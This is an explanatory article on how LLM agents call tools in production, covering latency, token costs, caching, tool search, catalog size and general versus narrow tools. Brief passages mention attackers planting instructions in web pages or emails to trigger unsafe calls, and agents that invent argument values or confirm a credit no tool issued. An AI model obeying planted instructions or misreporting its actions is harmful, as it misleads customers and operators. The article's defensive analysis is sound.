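# Tool use by LLM agents in production: weighing latency, context and unsafe calls

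## What happens when an LLM agent calls a tool, and what can it cost?

A large language model (LLM) produces text and cannot look up an order, send a refund or delete a file on its own. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop, where it can call tools (functions that read data, change records or run commands) and read their results before it continues. Programmers were the first to use such agents at scale. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of traffic to its Claude models, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

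Each tool call takes time, uses part of the limited amount of text that the model can attend to, and may do harm that nobody can undo. A design that reduces one of these problems often makes another worse. An ordinary request to an online shop, "refund order 1182", shows where each problem arises.

### One request through the loop

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe an agent as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the prompt, runs the tool calls and keeps track of the task. The division matters because the model only writes text, so anything that happens to the shop's money happens in the harness or the systems behind it.

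The harness first assembles the context, which is the text available to the model at one step. The context includes the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the tool definitions. It has a fixed limit, which providers count in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. A tool definition consists of a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. The refund tool might have the name `refund_order`, a one-line description, and a schema with two required arguments, an order number and an amount. The context doesn't include the code behind the tool. All the tools an agent could call make up its tool catalog, and the definitions in a big catalog can take up much of the context before the agent starts work.

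The shop's own programmers don't have to write the tool definitions. A payment company, for example, might run a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The harness requests the server's list of tools, receives the definitions in a common format, and later sends its calls to the same server.

Next the model writes a call, which in the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments, here order 1182 and $60. The call is only a request, so it can be checked before anything runs, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, recommends that a person always be able to deny it. If nobody denies it, the harness runs the refund function and sends the model a new request containing the earlier conversation, the call and the result.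 The result has the same identifier as the call, some content ("refund completed") and, if something broke, an error flag. The model may then call another tool or answer the customer, and the loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this loop, and OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes substantially the same one in five steps.

Tools differ in what they leave behind. Looking up order 1182 leaves the shop's records as they were. Refunding it has a side effect, a change in the world outside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, express a single call as

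Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

The harness runs tool *d* with arguments *u* while the world is in state *s*. The call returns feedback *f* to the model and leaves the world in state *s*′, which the model can't observe directly. A lookup leaves the state unchanged (*s*′ = *s*), but a refund changes it, and at that point the agent's only information about the change is in *f*.

A harness cannot reliably tell from a tool's name whether the tool reads or writes, so MCP lets a server attach hints to a tool's definition: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether it is idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call has no further effect. MCP's defaults treat a tool without hints as one that writes, may destroy data and is not safe to repeat. These defaults are sensible, but the hints do not restrict what a tool can do, as a March 2026 post on the Model Context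 Protocol (2026) blog concedes, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

### Seconds, tokens and expected harm

Latency, the delay between a request and its result, is the drawback that users notice. Every tool call adds at least one round trip, because the model has to write the call, wait for the harness to run it, and start again on a longer text. Anthropic warns that for light tasks this overhead can exceed the work itself, and OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide advises developers to make fewer requests. The engineering newsletter ByteByteGo estimates in *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop* that one extra second per model call adds about half a minute to a long task. The heaviest tasks could take more than a hundred model calls, which would add more than a minute and a half.

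Tokens cost money and take up room in the context window. The expense is easy to underestimate because the harness resends the whole conversation on every pass, so in a task of ten passes, the shop pays for each tool definition ten times. Prompt caching reduces this expense by storing the opening part of a prompt, which the provider then charges less to reuse. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The cached text lasts five minutes by default, and each use renews it. The new prompt must match the cached text exactly from the start, and the tool definitions come first, so editing one definition normally makes the entire cache useless.

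Caching lowers what the shop pays for tokens but doesn't reduce the number of tokens in the context, as Anthropic's *Manage tool context* points out. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how calls and results fill the context over a long task, and how the model can then lose track of its original goal or of facts it read earlier.

Expected harm is the probability that a call does damage, multiplied by the size of the damage. If one refund request in 500 leads to a second payment of $60, the expected harm is 12 cents per request. Most harms, such as a leaked medical record, are harder to price, and good data on the probabilities are scarce. The broadest figures come from Anthropic, whose researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with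 at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, but Claude did the classifying, privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and they could not always tell a real action from a simulated one. The sample also counts individual calls, so a coding session with hundreds of small file edits counts for far more than a support chat that ends in a single payment. An agent whose main job is to issue refunds will have a much higher share of hard-to-reverse calls. An irreversible call is not necessarily harmful, and most emails to customers are fine.

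Xu and colleagues combine the number of calls, latency, fees and risk in one cost function. This is convenient notation, but it doesn't specify how many seconds of waiting are equivalent to a dollar of expected harm.

### Four ways a call can fail

The same notation helps distinguish four failures that need different remedies. The error can be in the tool *d*, the arguments *u*, the resulting state *s*′, or feedback *f* that does not show what *s*′ is.

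An agent might pick the wrong tool by cancelling order 1182 when the customer wanted to keep the goods and get a partial refund for late delivery. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) put wrong-tool errors at 24.07% for Grok-4 and 8.02% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking, but the Gemini model refused tasks far more often (24.56% against 3.72%). Both models are old, so the exact rates are probably a poor guide to current agents, though the trade-off between acting wrongly and not acting is likely to remain.

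An agent can choose the right tool but pass it a wrong argument. Leaving out a value is the milder mistake. If a required order number is missing, the tool returns an error, and Claude will usually try again two or three times, according to Anthropic. Inventing a value is worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, cites a test in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing arguments when they should have asked the user. A made-up order number that happens to exist will pass every format check.

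An agent can also call a tool with a real value that is wrong for the request. *CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents in production, includes a conversation in which the customer named one merchant and the agent looked up an order from another, a delivery from three days earlier with no refund on record. Because the call was a lookup, the customer only got an answer about the wrong order. The same mistake with a refund tool could have paid out money. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests for a similar error with two customer accounts that look alike.

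A call can also use the right tool with well-formed arguments and still be unsafe, meaning that its side effect is harmful or unauthorized. The refund for order 1182 may break the shop's policy, or a staff member may have paid it yesterday. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who wanted refunds for two orders, each to the other order's payment method, but would accept the original methods if that was not possible. The baseline agent went ahead with the customer's first preference before establishing whether policy allowed it. A version with a check before the write used the customer's fallback, the original payment methods. Attackers can also cause unsafe calls by planting instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page, email or calendar entry, as the Model Context Protocol blog explains.

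An agent may not know the outcome of a call, for example when a reply gets lost on the network. In a refund task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents in environments that change as they work, the first refund returns only the status "processing". The agent has to check the refund list or the order record to find out whether the payment succeeded. It may misinform the customer if it treats "processing" as success, or pay twice if it treats it as failure.

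*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, has a separate category for calls that are plausible individually but unsafe in combination. Some failures occur outside the call itself. *ToolFailBench* (2026) has labels for models that skip a necessary tool, ignore a tool's result, add invented data to it, or call a tool for no reason. In one support task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, no available tool can issue a credit, and the agent fails if it confirms one to the customer anyway.

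### A lookup before the refund

Suppose the shop's only change is to require the agent to look up an order before refunding it. The figures below are invented except for the token prices, which are those of Claude Opus 5.5, at $20 per million output tokens and $5 per million tokens written to the cache. The instructions and tool definitions take 6,000 tokens, and the customer's message, with some account details, takes 500. Each tool call or final answer takes 100 tokens, and each tool result takes 300. A model pass lasts two seconds, and a tool runs for half a second. One request in 500 concerns a $60 order that somebody has already refunded.

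| | Refund at once | Lookup, then refund |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 2 | 3 |
| Delay | 4.5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Input tokens over all passes | 13,400 | 20,700 |
| Input tokens at the last pass | 6,900 | 7,300 |
| Price without caching | 5.8 cents | 8.9 cents |
| Price with instructions and definitions already cached | 1.1 cents | 1.6 cents |
| Expected loss from double refunds | 12 cents | close to zero |

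The lookup lengthens the customer's wait by more than half. It increases the number of tokens the model processes by about the same proportion, although the context grows by only 400 tokens, because most of the increase comes from processing the same text again. Caching that text therefore cuts the extra charge from about three cents to half a cent. The lookup avoids an expected loss of 12 cents, so on these figures it is well worth having, unless customers care a great deal about waiting another two and a half seconds.

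The result depends heavily on the last row. If the payment system rejects a second refund for the same order, the expected loss is zero and the lookup prevents no double payments, though it may still catch a wrong order number by showing the agent whose order it is. Otherwise, the lookup reduces the risk of a double payment but does not eliminate it. A colleague can refund order 1182 in the seconds between the agent's lookup and its payment, and a refund that is still processing may not yet appear in the order record.

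## How many tools can an agent have before cost and accuracy suffer?

The shop's refund agent needed 6,000 tokens for its instructions and tool definitions. An agent connected to several outside services can need ten times as many before it receives a request. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup with five MCP servers and 58 tools, whose definitions take about 55,000 tokens. Jira, a project tracker, would add another 17,000, and Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000.

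Toolsets with fewer tools don't always use far fewer tokens, because some definitions are much longer than others. In Anthropic's example, 35 GitHub tools take about 26,000 tokens and 11 Slack tools take 21,000, so a Slack definition is on average about two and a half times as long as a GitHub one. The count also depends on the model, because each model family splits text into tokens differently. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that the definitions of 120 networking tools at Alibaba Cloud took more than 166,000 tokens on two Qwen models, but about a third of that on a model with more efficient tokenization.

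Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) report in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* that PayPal's tool definitions took up 140,200 tokens at the start of every conversation, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window. They attribute this to a catalog of more than 2,000 tools, which would mean about 70 tokens per tool. But the five definitions that a typical search returns take about 2,500 tokens, or 500 each. At that length, 140,200 tokens would cover fewer than 300 tools, so the whole catalog was probably never in the context.

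Long lists of tool definitions also slow the agent down. Qwen3-MAX took more than 100 seconds to read the prompt, choose a tool and write the arguments when it had 120 tools, and more than 200 seconds when it had 180.

### Ten steps, with and without caching

Suppose an agent with Anthropic's 55,000 tokens of definitions takes ten steps on Claude Opus 5.5, at the prices given earlier. Without caching, the definitions alone add up to 550,000 input tokens and cost $2.20. With caching, the first step writes them to the cache for 27.5 cents and the other nine read them for 1.1 cents each, for a total of about 37 cents. If the agent waits more than five minutes for a person's approval, the cache expires and the next step has to write the definitions again for another 27.5 cents.

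Li and colleagues calculated the cost of a real task of about ten rounds with 60 tools, assuming that the cache worked from the second round on. The total was about $1.00 on Claude Opus 4.5, which processed 929,240 tokens, and 9 cents on GPT-5.2, which processed 271,000.

Cached definitions still take up context. Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, explain that the cache holds the internal state the model computed while reading the start of the prompt. Reusing it saves computation, but the model still attends to every cached token at each step. In the ten-step example, the definitions fill more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window at every step, whether the shop pays $2.20 for them or 37 cents.

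### Is there a limit at 30 to 50 tools?

A bigger catalog tends to contain more tools that look alike. Anthropic says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Irrelevant definitions also distract the model. As Li and colleagues' catalog grew, the model chose more wrong tools and wrote more malformed calls, and the share of requests in which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. They compare these errors to a known weakness with long prompts, in which models overlook information in the middle.

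How similar the tools are may matter more than how many there are. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of badly documented tools, found that a bad definition added about the same cost whether the agent had only that tool or nine unrelated ones as well. In *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests agents on earth science, agents with 170 tools scored 9.8 points lower than agents with six and used 19% more tokens. The added tools offered similar ways to do the same analysis, but with different assumptions about units and variables, and agents mixed up their outputs. Scores did not fall steadily as the catalog grew, which is hard to reconcile with a simple limit on the number of tools.

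Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the current documentation, nevertheless puts the point at which Claude gets worse at choosing tools at 30 to 50. It gives no data for this, and no separate figures for the models it covers, which range from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026), in *HumanMCP*, ran the most direct test of catalog size, although on small, old models. They gave each model 500 requests, with one correct tool hidden among 10, 50 or 100:

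| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

Accuracy did not drop suddenly as tools were added. It fell slightly less per added tool between 50 and 100 tools than between 10 and 50, though a dip between the tested tool counts could have gone unnoticed. Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose correctly 87.4% of the time with 500 tools, but only 65% of the time with 2,000. Language models wrote the requests, which were tidier than what people type, so accuracy with real users might be lower at every tool count.

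Newer models handle long tool lists better. On Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, Claude Opus 4 scored 49% with every definition loaded and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.5%. Accuracy still drops with longer lists in some tests. Li and colleagues found that on ToolBench, a public benchmark, Qwen3.6-plus chose the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% from 640. In *TRACER* (2026), GPT-5.4 was 4.7 points more accurate with five well-chosen tools than with all 128, while Grok-4 did about equally well either way. On a set of banking tasks, both models did better with the full list.

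*How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* reports problems at about 40 tools, which is within Anthropic's range. With that many default tools, GitHub's coding assistant in the VS Code editor ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls. GitHub cut the default set to 13. With the smaller set, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2 to 5 percentage points more of the tasks on coding benchmarks, and users got complete responses 400 milliseconds sooner on average. GitHub put the other tools into four groups that the model can open when needed, instead of merging them into a few general tools.

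The range of 30 to 50 tools is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb. A developer would learn more by testing the agent's own catalog, since 15 nearly identical refund tools could cause more errors than 100 unrelated ones. Anthropic's documentation doesn't give accuracy figures by catalog size for the newest Claude models.

### How tool search works

Tool search keeps most tool definitions out of the context until the agent looks for them. It first indexes the text that describes each tool. Anthropic's search covers names, descriptions and arguments. PayPal's index also includes a description of each tool's server, which helps when a request mentions a field of work but no particular function.

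The agent sends a query by calling a search tool that is always in its context. For the refund request, the query might be "return money for an order". Keyword search scores each tool by the words it shares with the query, usually with the BM25 formula, which gives rare words more weight. It is good at matching exact names and identifiers. Semantic search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. This lets it match "return money" to a tool named `refund_order`.

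The gateways at PayPal and Alibaba use both methods and merge the two rankings. With the constant that PayPal uses, a tool that comes in position *r*₁ on one list and *r*₂ on the other gets the score

1/(60 + *r*₁) + 1/(60 + *r*₂)

A tool that ranks second for keywords and tenth for meaning scores 0.030, while a tool that ranks first on one list and is missing from the other scores 0.016. A tool that both methods rank moderately well therefore beats one that only a single method ranks first. PayPal's gateway takes 15 candidates from each list and merges them to return five tools.

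Finally, the chosen definitions enter the context. Anthropic's service returns up to five by default and adds them at the end of the conversation, which leaves the cached start of the prompt intact. They stay there, so Claude can use the same tools later without another search. PayPal's gateway instead gives the agent two permanent tools, one that searches and one that runs the tool the search found. OpenAI's version, as Caldwell and U describe it, keeps a short name and description of each tool or group of tools in the context and holds back only the full definitions. This takes more tokens, but it shows the model roughly which tools exist.

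A gateway can also prevent some unsafe calls. Alibaba's gateway checks the user's identity when the agent searches for tools and again when the agent calls one, so an agent working for a junior employee could neither find nor run a tool reserved for managers.

### What tool search saves

In Anthropic's internal tests, tool search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model gained about a third as much, presumably because it had less trouble with the full list of tools. Anthropic has not released the tests, so outsiders can't check how many tools they included or how hard the tasks were.

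Li and colleagues measured time and tokens on common cloud-management requests. The model was Qwen3-Plus, and the figures are averages per request:

| Tools shown to the model | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.2 seconds | 21,220 |
| 30 | 8.3 seconds | 39,540 |
| 60 | 14.4 seconds | 79,750 |
| All 372 | 55.7 seconds | 505,860 |

Showing the model 15 tools was 8.9 times faster than showing it all 372 and used 23.8 times fewer tokens. The comparison stops at 372 because thousands of tool definitions wouldn't fit in the model's context.

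Tool search saves a much smaller share of tokens over a whole session than at the start, because tool definitions make up less of the total once the agent has read files and results. PayPal reports a 99% cut, from 140,200 tokens to 1,300, but that is before the first search, which adds about 2,500. Anthropic's 85% figure also describes the start of a conversation. VentureBeat reports an OpenAI test of GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers, in which tool search reduced total tokens by 47% with no change in accuracy. The most realistic figures come from Caldwell and U's experiments on VS Code users, where tool search reduced the median user's tokens over a session by 9% with GPT-5.4, 11% with GPT-5.5 and about 18% with Claude models.

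### When the search misses

If the search doesn't return the right tool, the model can't choose it. Stacklok, a company with a competing search product, tested Anthropic's tool search in December 2025 with 2,792 tools and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model wrote one request for each tool, and only that tool counted as correct. Anthropic's search found the right tool in 48% of cases, and Claude chose it in 34%. The figures for Stacklok's own product were 98% and 94%. Stacklok also cites a test by another company, Arcade, in which Anthropic's search found the right tool among 4,027 in 56% of cases with pattern matching and 64% with BM25.

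Stacklok has an interest in the outcome, and its test requests were artificial. When two servers offered equivalent tools, choosing the "wrong" one counted as an error, but this rule applied to both products, so it can't explain the gap between them. The gap probably exists because Anthropic's built-in search matches only text, while Stacklok's also matches meaning. Studies with no stake in Anthropic's product found similar weaknesses in keyword search. Laddha and colleagues found that BM25 put the right tool in its top 10 only 61% of the time in a catalog of 2,000 tools. Li and colleagues at Alibaba found that it put the right tool in its top 15 67.7% of the time in a catalog of 3,616, and that adding semantic search raised this to 98.2%.

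Poor tool search can be worse than none. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right tool 59% of the time from BM25's top ten results, compared with 65% when it was given all 2,000 tools. With semantic search, its accuracy rose to 76%.

Caldwell and U describe a similar switch in VS Code, which first used Anthropic's search and then replaced it with its own semantic search. The rate of user errors with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then fell by 4%, a far smaller improvement than one would expect from Stacklok's numbers. Programmers mostly use a handful of tools that VS Code always keeps loaded, so a weak search matters less there than in a test where every request depends on it. Anthropic now lets Claude request more than five results, and developers can use their own semantic search.

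Search also often fails when a task needs several tools. Given a request to create a load balancer, which spreads traffic over several servers, it will probably find the tool for creating one but may miss the tools for setting up the network that the load balancer needs first. In Alibaba's catalog of 3,616 tools, a single search found all the necessary tools for only 24.5% of such requests. Letting the model search again raised this to 56.1%, but it never found the complete set when a task needed five or more tools. Li and colleagues worked out in advance which tools depend on which, and returned them together. Their method scored 100%, though their test probably defines the necessary tools by the same dependencies, which would make a perfect score unsurprising.

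A search that finds the right kind of tool can still rank the wrong one first. For a request to schedule a meeting, PayPal's search ranked `respond_to_meeting` above `create_event`. Saha and colleagues report that the right tool came first for 84.8% of 45 test requests and appeared in the top five for 95.6%. The 84.8% figure can't be right, because the two groups that make up the total scored 84.6% and 75.6%, which combine to about 78%. They did not test whether agents completed more tasks with the gateway than without it.

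When a tool search finds no match, Anthropic's service returns an empty list rather than an error. An agent could easily conclude that the tool doesn't exist and tell a customer that the shop can't give refunds. If the search returns a poor match and the agent tries it, the failed attempt stays in the context and may affect later decisions. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) therefore uses separate branches of the agent to search for tools and try them. This is reasonable for lookups but risky for refunds, because even a trial refund pays out real money.

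Every search also takes time. PayPal's searches took 572 milliseconds on average, and 5% took longer than 936 milliseconds, against a company target of 500. The model must also make an extra pass to write the query. GitHub argues in its documentation that a smaller context on every later turn more than makes up for the delay. The VS Code experiments support this for coding: the median time to complete a turn fell by about 5% with both GPT models. A support agent that handles one refund and stops has few later turns to make up the delay. Anthropic recommends loading every tool if there are fewer than ten, and otherwise keeping the three to five most used ones loaded.

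Some of the search for tools can happen before the model starts. GitHub noticed that when a user asked Copilot to fix a bug and merge the change, the model often opened several wrong groups of tools before it found the merge tool. Copilot now compares the request with all the tools first and loads the likely ones. In benchmarks, this made the needed tool visible from the start 94.5% of the time, compared with 69% for the fixed default list.

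### How long should the shortlist be?

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it gives the model more chances to choose a wrong one. Li and colleagues write the trade-off as a product:

overall accuracy = P(right tool is on the list) × P(model chooses it, given that it is on the list)

When the search returned five tools from the catalog of 3,616, the list included the right one 86.4% of the time. The model then chose it 87.6% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 75.7%. With 15 tools, the list included the right one 98.2% of the time and the model then chose it 82.9% of the time. Overall accuracy was 81.4%, the best of any list length tested. With 50 tools, the list included the right one slightly more often, but the model then chose it only 81% of the time, and overall accuracy fell to about 80%. Accuracy was nearly the same with 15 tools as with 50, so the better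 reason to prefer 15 is that the model has far fewer tokens to read. Most of the errors with 15 tools occurred when the list included the right tool but the model chose another, so a better search would hardly help.

Researchers at Meta have proposed a measure that also takes luck into account. If an agent has 58 tools and four of them would do the job, a random list of 20 will usually contain at least one. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, therefore compare a search's success rate with that of a random draw:

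bits over random = log₂(*P*_obs / *P*_rand), where *P*_rand = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here *N* is the number of tools in the catalog, *R* the number that would work, and *K* the number on the list. C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to pick *K* tools from *N*. Each additional bit means the search beats chance by another factor of two. With *N* = 58 and *R* = 4, a random list of five contains a suitable tool 31% of the time, so a perfect search scores 1.7 bits. A random list of 20 contains one 83% of the time, so a perfect search scores 0.28 bits. When the list contains all 58 tools, the score is zero.

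That score is zero because showing every tool involves no selection, and it would be zero even for a model that always chose correctly. Repantis and colleagues link the zero to the wrong choices that agents make when they see every tool, but this link is weak. The measure is better suited to detecting a search that looks successful only because it returns long lists.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, tested the measure by training a small program to decide, for each request, when to stop adding tools to the list. The program earned a larger reward for finding the right tool with a shorter list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose one tool for each of 120 requests, from lists drawn from a catalog of 370 tools. The program's lists averaged 2.2 tools, and when they included the right one, Claude chose it 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% for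 a fixed list of five. This is partly because short lists tend to contain the right tool only when the request is easy. Across all requests, the fixed list did slightly better, with 73.3% correct against 71.7%, a difference of about two requests.

The adaptive list had an advantage on harder requests. On ToolBench, when the search ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, a fixed list of five always missed it, while the adaptive list included it 16.7% of the time. The fixed list again did better overall, at 64.7% against 61.9%.

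## Should an agent get a few general tools or many narrow ones?

A developer can also shorten a tool catalog by replacing many tools with one that does all their jobs. A shell tool can run any terminal command, and a SQL tool can run any SQL query. Models know shell commands and SQL from training, so the definitions can be short. Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, estimate that a shell agent needs 200 to 600 tokens of instructions, compared with 2,000 to 55,000 tokens of definitions for an agent that loads all its MCP tools at the start.

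The drawback of a very general tool is that an agent can do almost any kind of damage with it. A narrow tool does one job, such as closing an account, and its programmer decides in advance what a call may change.

### Closing inactive accounts

The online shop wants its agent to close every account that nobody has used for two years, which is 40 accounts out of 50,000. With a SQL tool, the agent looks up how the accounts table is laid out, lists the matching accounts, and closes them all with one statement:

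`UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed' WHERE last_used < '2024-12-05';`

A general tool, `update_record`, takes a table name, a record number and new values for any of the record's fields. A narrow tool, `close_account`, takes only an account number. Its code checks that the account has been inactive for two years and has no open orders or store credit, and then closes it. With either tool, the agent also needs a tool that lists accounts.

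The token figures below are invented. Each tool definition takes 150 tokens, the table layout 800, the list of 40 accounts 600, a short call 100 and a confirmation 50. The last column is for a version of the narrow tool that accepts up to 50 account numbers at once.

| | Raw SQL | `update_record` | `close_account` | `close_account` with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 | 41 | 41 | 2 |
| Tokens added to the context | 1,900 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1,650 |
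| Worst outcome of one call | Loss of all the data that the tool can reach | Any one record overwritten | One inactive account closed against its owner's wishes | 50 such accounts closed |

If the agent forgets the `WHERE` condition, the SQL statement closes all 50,000 accounts. The generic tool can eventually do as much damage, but it needs a separate call for each record, which gives somebody a chance to notice. Both tools also skip anything else that closing an account should involve, such as cancelling a subscription, unless the database does it automatically.

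The narrow tool is safer only because of the checks in its code. Without them, a confused agent could use `close_account` to close every account in the shop, one at a time. The programmer may also get the checks wrong, for example by overlooking customers who order by phone. But the programmer writes the rule once and a colleague can review it, while the SQL agent writes a new rule for every request.

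The single-account tools use almost four times as many tokens as SQL because they need 40 separate calls. Letting the tools accept a list of accounts removes that disadvantage, as would a script that makes the calls. Narrow tools still use more tokens once the agent has other jobs to do. Thirty more jobs would need at least 30 more definitions, which would add at least 4,500 tokens to every step without tool search, while the SQL tool's definition would stay at 150 tokens.

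### Would Vercel's gains carry over to an agent that changes data?

In *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, the web hosting company Vercel describes d0, an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. d0 had 17 tools, including separate ones for searching the table descriptions, planning a query and checking its syntax. Vercel replaced them with a shell for reading the files that describe the data and a tool that runs SQL. On five test questions with Claude Opus 4.5, successes rose from four to five, average time fell from 274.8 seconds to 77.4, and average token use fell from about 102,000 to 61,000.

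Five questions are too few to show that the agent became more accurate. The published step counts are also inconsistent. One question took the old agent 100 steps, so its average over five questions should be at least 20, but Vercel reports about 12. The company removed much of the agent's prompt and its validation code at the same time, so the test can't isolate the effect of having fewer tools. Vercel gives much of the credit to its well-organized data documentation and warns that direct file access would not make up for messy data.

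The choice of general tool can greatly affect accuracy, cost and speed. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) compared agents on questions about GitHub issues. The SQL agent answered all of them correctly, while the shell agent got 52.7% right, cost 6.5 times as much and took nine times as long. The gap narrowed considerably after engineers fixed a slow shell program and corrected five test questions.

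Both tests involved only reading data. An agent that answers questions can try several queries and discard the bad ones, but one that closes accounts changes something with every attempt. Vercel also gave d0 read-only access to its data warehouse, so a bad query could give an employee a wrong answer but could not damage the data.

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, provide better evidence on agents that change records. They ran 729 tasks on three business platforms. One agent used existing MCP tools, and another used a terminal to call each platform's programming interface (API) directly. These are the success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

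| Platform | Number of MCP tools | Success with MCP tools | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5% | 73.6% |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2% | 76.5% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6% | 67.6% |

The average price per task was similar, at $0.51 with MCP tools and $0.56 with a terminal. The MCP agents failed mainly because their tools didn't cover the work. When asked to order an iPad on ServiceNow, the agent found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead. ERPNext's seven tools, which can create, read, update or delete any type of record, came much closer to the terminal's performance. A single tool that could call any part of the API performed nearly as well as the terminal. Bechard and colleagues used existing MCP servers without modifying them, and a company that writes narrow tools for its own agent's jobs could avoid many of these failures.

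Vercel's higher success rate could therefore carry over to agents that change data, at least where the existing narrow tools have gaps. The safety of such agents is less clear. Bechard and colleagues' automatic checks confirmed that the requested change had happened, but not that everything else had stayed the same. A separate audit of the agents' write requests found that unintended changes were rare with both kinds of agent, but even rare mistakes may be too frequent when one call can close 50,000 accounts.

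Narrow tools can also raise the success rate when they suit the task. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), agents fixed broken Android apps more often with a dedicated tool for running a build than with a shell alone. A build is a well-defined operation that the agent repeats many times, so one narrow tool can handle all of it.

### Merging, splitting and renaming tools

These comparisons changed both what the agents could do and how their tools were presented. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied only the presentation. They rewrote 168 operations, such as setting a thermostat or adding a calendar event, as up to 32 equivalent toolsets. Eleven models then received the same 2,748 requests with the different toolsets. Software translated every valid call back into the original operation, so any difference in success came from how the tools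 were presented. Liu and colleagues call this difference schema bias.

In the shop, merging might replace `close_account` and `change_email` with a single `manage_account` tool that has an `operation` argument. Splitting might turn a `close_account` tool that takes a reason into `close_account_inactive` and `close_account_fraud`. Renaming might add a prefix to a tool's name or replace the name with a meaningless code.

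Merging all the tools in a domain into one lowered success rates by a median of 19 percentage points across nine models. Qwen2.5-32B lost about one point, while Gemma-4-12B fell from 79% to zero. Merging related operations usually did less harm than merging unrelated ones. The newest Qwen3.5 models lost less than seven points when the merged tool listed all its arguments separately, but their success rates fell to between 20% and 25% when it put them all in one nested object.

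Splitting tools did little harm in most cases, even when it produced ten times as many. Giving the tools meaningless names cut Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 54% to 27%. The other models' results changed by at most three points, presumably because the descriptions still identified the tools.

Success rates fell most when one action was split across several calls. In one version, the model had to open a transaction, supply each argument in a separate call and then confirm. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 28%, often because the model lost track of the transaction. The newest models did much better. Developers often add such steps for validation or auditing, so they should check that their model can follow them.

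Some models chose the right operation but wrote the call in the wrong form, for example by calling `close_account` when the only tool was `manage_account`. Liu and colleagues call these schema-form failures. To measure them, they reran the tests and carried out the intended operation instead of rejecting the call. With fully merged tools, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate by 69 points, from 7% to about 76%, so schema-form failures caused nearly all of its loss from merging. For the newest Qwen3.5 models, the increase was close to zero.

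Newer models still have trouble with merged tools in other settings. Full merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores by 26 to 67 points on three public benchmarks. Those tests dropped invalid calls without returning an error, so the loss would probably be smaller with a harness that lets the model try again. The scores of two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, also varied by 32 points between equivalent toolsets, and were lowest when the models were given the operations from every domain at once.

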